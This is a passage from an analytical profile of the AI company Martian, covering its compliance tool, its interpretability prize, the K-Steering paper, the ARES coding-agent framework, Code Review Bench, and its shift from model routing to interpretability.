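When a router can send a prompt to hundreds of models, lawyers at a bank or hospital may also have to approve each one before use. Martian launched a compliance tool called Airlock alongside the Accenture partnership, according to Plushcap's list of the company's blog posts. Upadhyay told VentureBeat that the new compliance feature would let companies set up their policies automatically. By January 2026, Martian was promising on its home page that customers would know whether they could use a new model as soon as it came out. That is plausible for rules that depend on facts software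 can look up, such as where a provider stores data. Finding out whether a model gives biased or unsafe answers takes testing, and there is no known public account of how Airlock would do it.

### A prize for interpretability

In December 2025, Martian launched a $1 million prize for interpretability research at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to NBC News' *At AI’s biggest gathering, its inner workings remain a mystery*. Upadhyay, who spoke for the company, compared the field to physics at a stage when nobody knows whether electrons exist or how to measure them.

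The field was also divided about its goals. Google's interpretability team had just moved away from full reverse-engineering, while Leo Gao, OpenAI's head of interpretability, announced a deeper push to understand networks completely. Gao and Neel Nanda of the Google team both reviewed Martian's call for research. Martian's goals overlapped with those of both sides, since it wanted practical tools as well as better mathematical foundations.

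In the call, Martian described four faults that a sceptic could find in the field. The first is that much of the work is not truly mechanistic. An explanation may fit the examples a researcher studied without identifying the computation behind them, and then it tends to fail on new inputs. For example, a neuron that seems to stand for one concept often also responds to several unrelated ones. Martian also complained that the work is not useful enough to engineers. Google DeepMind had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple classifier on a safety task, and had given them lower priority.

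Even the successes are incomplete. In one famous case, researchers traced how the small model GPT-2 completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", but their explanation covers sentences built on that template, not ordinary text. The methods also don't scale well. Large labs have trained sparse autoencoders with up to tens of millions of features and still captured only part of one model's activity. Reasoning models are even harder to interpret because most methods study a single pass through the network, which produces one token, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers.

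Martian centred the prize on code generation because code is unusually easy to check. Researchers can run a program, inspect its state at each step and often say exactly what the correct result would be. This makes it easier to test hypotheses about which algorithm a model is following. Upadhyay and Ginsberg had relied on the same ease of checking in their maths-tutoring study. Code generation was also the largest industrial use of language models, so people would quickly adopt a method that worked there.

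A method that works well on code might not carry over to the many safety worries that concern things like deception, for which there is no equivalent of a test suite. By Martian's own standard, a finding that doesn't generalise is worth much less.

Martian wanted researchers to show that their methods were useful by comparing them with simple alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, and by checking that a change to a model did not break things that already worked. It warned that comparing interpretability methods only with each other can make weak methods look good.

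The prize money could go to promising projects as grants or to finished work as awards. Applications were due by 1 February 2026, but no announcement of winners is known as of early December.

### Steering several behaviours at once

Research that Martian had published seven months earlier does not fully meet that standard. It concerns steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity as it writes, without retraining it. In a common method, a researcher records the model's average activity when it writes in a formal tone, for example, and subtracts the average when it doesn't. The researcher then adds the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activity whenever a formal tone is wanted. This can work for one behaviour, but steering two or three at once requires averaging their vectors, which weakens each one, and the vectors can interfere with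 each other.

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, proposed a method called K-Steering, where K is the number of behaviours. They trained one small neural network, a classifier, to recognise all the behaviours from the model's activity. As the model writes, the method then works as follows:

1. The classifier scores the current activity, *a*, for each behaviour.
2. The software computes a loss, *L*: the average score of the unwanted behaviours minus the average score of the wanted ones.
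3. It finds the gradient ∇*L*, the direction in which a small change to *a* would raise the loss fastest.
4. It moves the activity the opposite way, so that *a*′ = *a* − α∇*L*, where α sets the size of the step.

This method pushes the model in a direction that depends on the model's current activity, whereas a fixed vector always pushes in the same direction. The method can therefore account for how one behaviour affects another.

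Oozeer and colleagues tested K-Steering on three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They built two sets of questions, one that a model can answer in six conversational tones and one in ten debating styles. For each method, they raised α as far as they could before GPT-4o mini judged the text incoherent. K-Steering beat two other steering methods on every model, with one, two or three behaviours at a time, except for one tie.

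The scores came from a second classifier with the same design as the one used for steering, but trained on separate examples. The shared design is a concern because K-Steering works by raising a classifier's scores, and a similar classifier might give higher scores for changes that a reader would never notice. To check this, Oozeer and colleagues had a language model judge the text in 15 cases, chosen because K-Steering and the averaging method differed most in them. Its judgment matched the classifier's in 10. Random guessing would match at least that many about 15% of the time, so this is weak support.

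The main comparison also omits the obvious alternative of asking the model for a formal, concise answer. Prompting must work to some extent, since Oozeer and colleagues used it to produce the examples for the averaging method. K-Steering controls a model but does little to explain it. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, so a customer could not use it on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of this makes it a bad method, but it is not yet the kind of practical win that Martian asked for in December.

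### Training and grading coding agents

Martian's next two projects dealt with AI that writes and checks software. A coding agent repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and returns the result to the model. *ARES* (Agentic Research and Evaluation Suite) is open-source software for training the model inside such an agent by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and training makes successful behaviour more likely.

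Martian says traditional frameworks train the whole agent as one unit. ARES treats each request to the model as an observation and each reply as an action, so a researcher can see what the model received at each step and train it separately from the rest of the agent. Plushcap's *ARES*, a summary of Martian's January 2026 post, adds that the suite offers tens of thousands of coding tasks with checkable answers and lets models learn from many attempts at once.

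Martian says ARES also opens up new possibilities for mechanistic interpretability. This is reasonable, since studying behaviour over a long task requires a record of the task and a way to rerun it. But no interpretability result from ARES is yet known, and its most direct use is to make coding agents more capable, which the founders had criticised large AI companies for investing in.

Martian's *Code Review Bench* followed on 26 February 2026. It compares AI tools that review pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Its offline test uses 50 pull requests from five open-source projects, and each pull request has a list of the real problems a reviewer should catch. A language model checks whether each of a tool's comments describes a listed problem. The results give the tool's precision (the share of its comments that describe a listed problem) and recall (the share of listed problems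 it finds).

The weight given to precision and recall can decide how tools rank. Suppose there are 20 problems. One tool makes 10 comments and 6 are right, so its precision is 60% and its recall 30%. Another makes 40 comments and 12 are right, so its precision is 30% and its recall 60%. The tools tie at 0.40 on the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. On F0.5, which favours precision, the first tool gets 0.50 and the second 0.33. Developers who ignore a noisy reviewer would prefer the first tool, but the second might be better for a security check. Martian lets users adjust the weighting in its online dashboard.

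Companies could train their tools on the 50 public examples, so Martian also runs an online test on new pull requests from GitHub. In this test, a language model compares the review tool's suggestions with the changes developers made afterwards. Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*, a summary of one of Martian's posts, describes the two tests as checks on each other. If a tool does well on the public examples but badly online, one of the tests is probably flawed.

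The online test has its own weakness, since a developer may ignore a correct comment, and a bug that nobody fixes doesn't count at all. According to Plushcap's summary of another post, Martian also analysed more than 500,000 pull requests and found two patterns, one in which people take an active part in the review and one in which they barely do. In the second group, another AI may have made the fix attributed to the developer, in which case the score would partly measure whether one program accepts another's suggestions.

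Companies began using the results in their marketing on launch day, when Eisenkot (2026), in *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, advertised first place in precision for Baz, a code-review company. The benchmark, which does not involve looking inside any model, fits the argument in *Beyond Monoliths* that an orchestration company has good reason to pay for evaluation.

### A new home page during a router boom

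Martian was still advertising routing on its home page on 30 January 2026. Below a banner for the prize, the company promised better performance than any single language model. A chart showed the router scoring 75%, Claude Sonnet 55% and Claude Haiku 35%, but did not name the test. Martian also offered Airlock, a Gateway for reaching hundreds of models through one interface, and LLM Judge, which scores models on a customer's tasks. Its research on Model Mapping appeared further down the page.

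In a copy from 20 May 2026, Martian instead introduced itself as a team of researchers who had left the big labs to understand machine intelligence. It divided its work into measurement, explanation and application. Measurement is the careful study of how models behave, which would cover Code Review Bench. Explanation means theory, including the geometry of the features inside models and the mathematics of what models learn. Application means products that grow as the world uses language models more. Martian expects the best interpretability methods to need huge amounts of computing power, which the products are supposed to pay for. The founders' idea that a product should fund the research survived, but the page no longer mentioned the router, which it had earlier named as that product.

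Martian argued for this work by analogy, writing that people built bridges by trial and error before Newton but that nobody could arrive at a steam engine that way. However, Thomas Newcomen, an ironmonger, had a working steam engine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of such engines in 1824. Trial and error can produce a lot of progress, as it has with language models. Safety is a stronger reason to understand these models than the claim that progress will stop otherwise.

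Martian still seems to sell access to models. On 29 October 2026 the directory LLM Reference still listed its Gateway, with about 200 models, but noted that Martian's site now presented the company as an interpretability lab. According to an undated note on the personal website dsebastien, the routing business continues under a separate initiative called Thesean AI. No other known source mentions that name, so it needs confirmation.

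The home page changed in a year when routing was attracting a lot of money and attention. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many models, a deal also mentioned in *OpenRouter*, a blog post by the software agency NerdHeadz. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenRouter challenger closes seed round*, described a "growing crop" of routing firms that promise lower costs and less dependence on any one model maker. By November, Frontier's *Rent the Models. Own the Rules* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers, had profiled 56 routers and gateways. It also mentioned Martian.

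Nvidia was also promoting routing as a key part of the software behind AI agents. Butcher (2026), in *Nvidia has a pre-alpha for AI model routing*, reported that aiXplain traces its routing product to 2022. If that is right, aiXplain had a router before Martian showed its demo in March 2023, which is another reason to doubt the claim by Martian's founders that they invented the idea. Martian is not known to have publicly explained why it dropped the router from its home page just as the market grew.

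### Ginsberg's current role

Ginsberg's current role at Martian, if any, is not publicly known. FinSMEs called both founders co-CEOs in November 2023. The latest dated evidence of Ginsberg's position is a report from September 2024, which still named both as leading the company.

Since then Upadhyay has represented Martian in public. Accenture quoted Upadhyay in its announcement, VentureBeat in its article on the deal, and NBC News in its report on NeurIPS. Upadhyay, but not Ginsberg, is also an author of *Beyond Monoliths* and Code Review Bench. Martian's home page named no founders in May 2026. NeuronFeed, an undated company directory, lists Ginsberg as a co-founder of Martian but gives no current job. No paper, talk or company page from 2025 or 2026 is known to name Ginsberg.

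This doesn't show that Ginsberg has left. A founder who runs the business side may have no reason to co-author research papers, and Upadhyay is not an author of the K-Steering paper either. But Ginsberg often spoke for the company around its 2023 launch, so the later silence is a change, and it began before the company rewrote its home page. "Co-founder" is accurate either way, but "co-CEO" is safe only if dated to November 2023.
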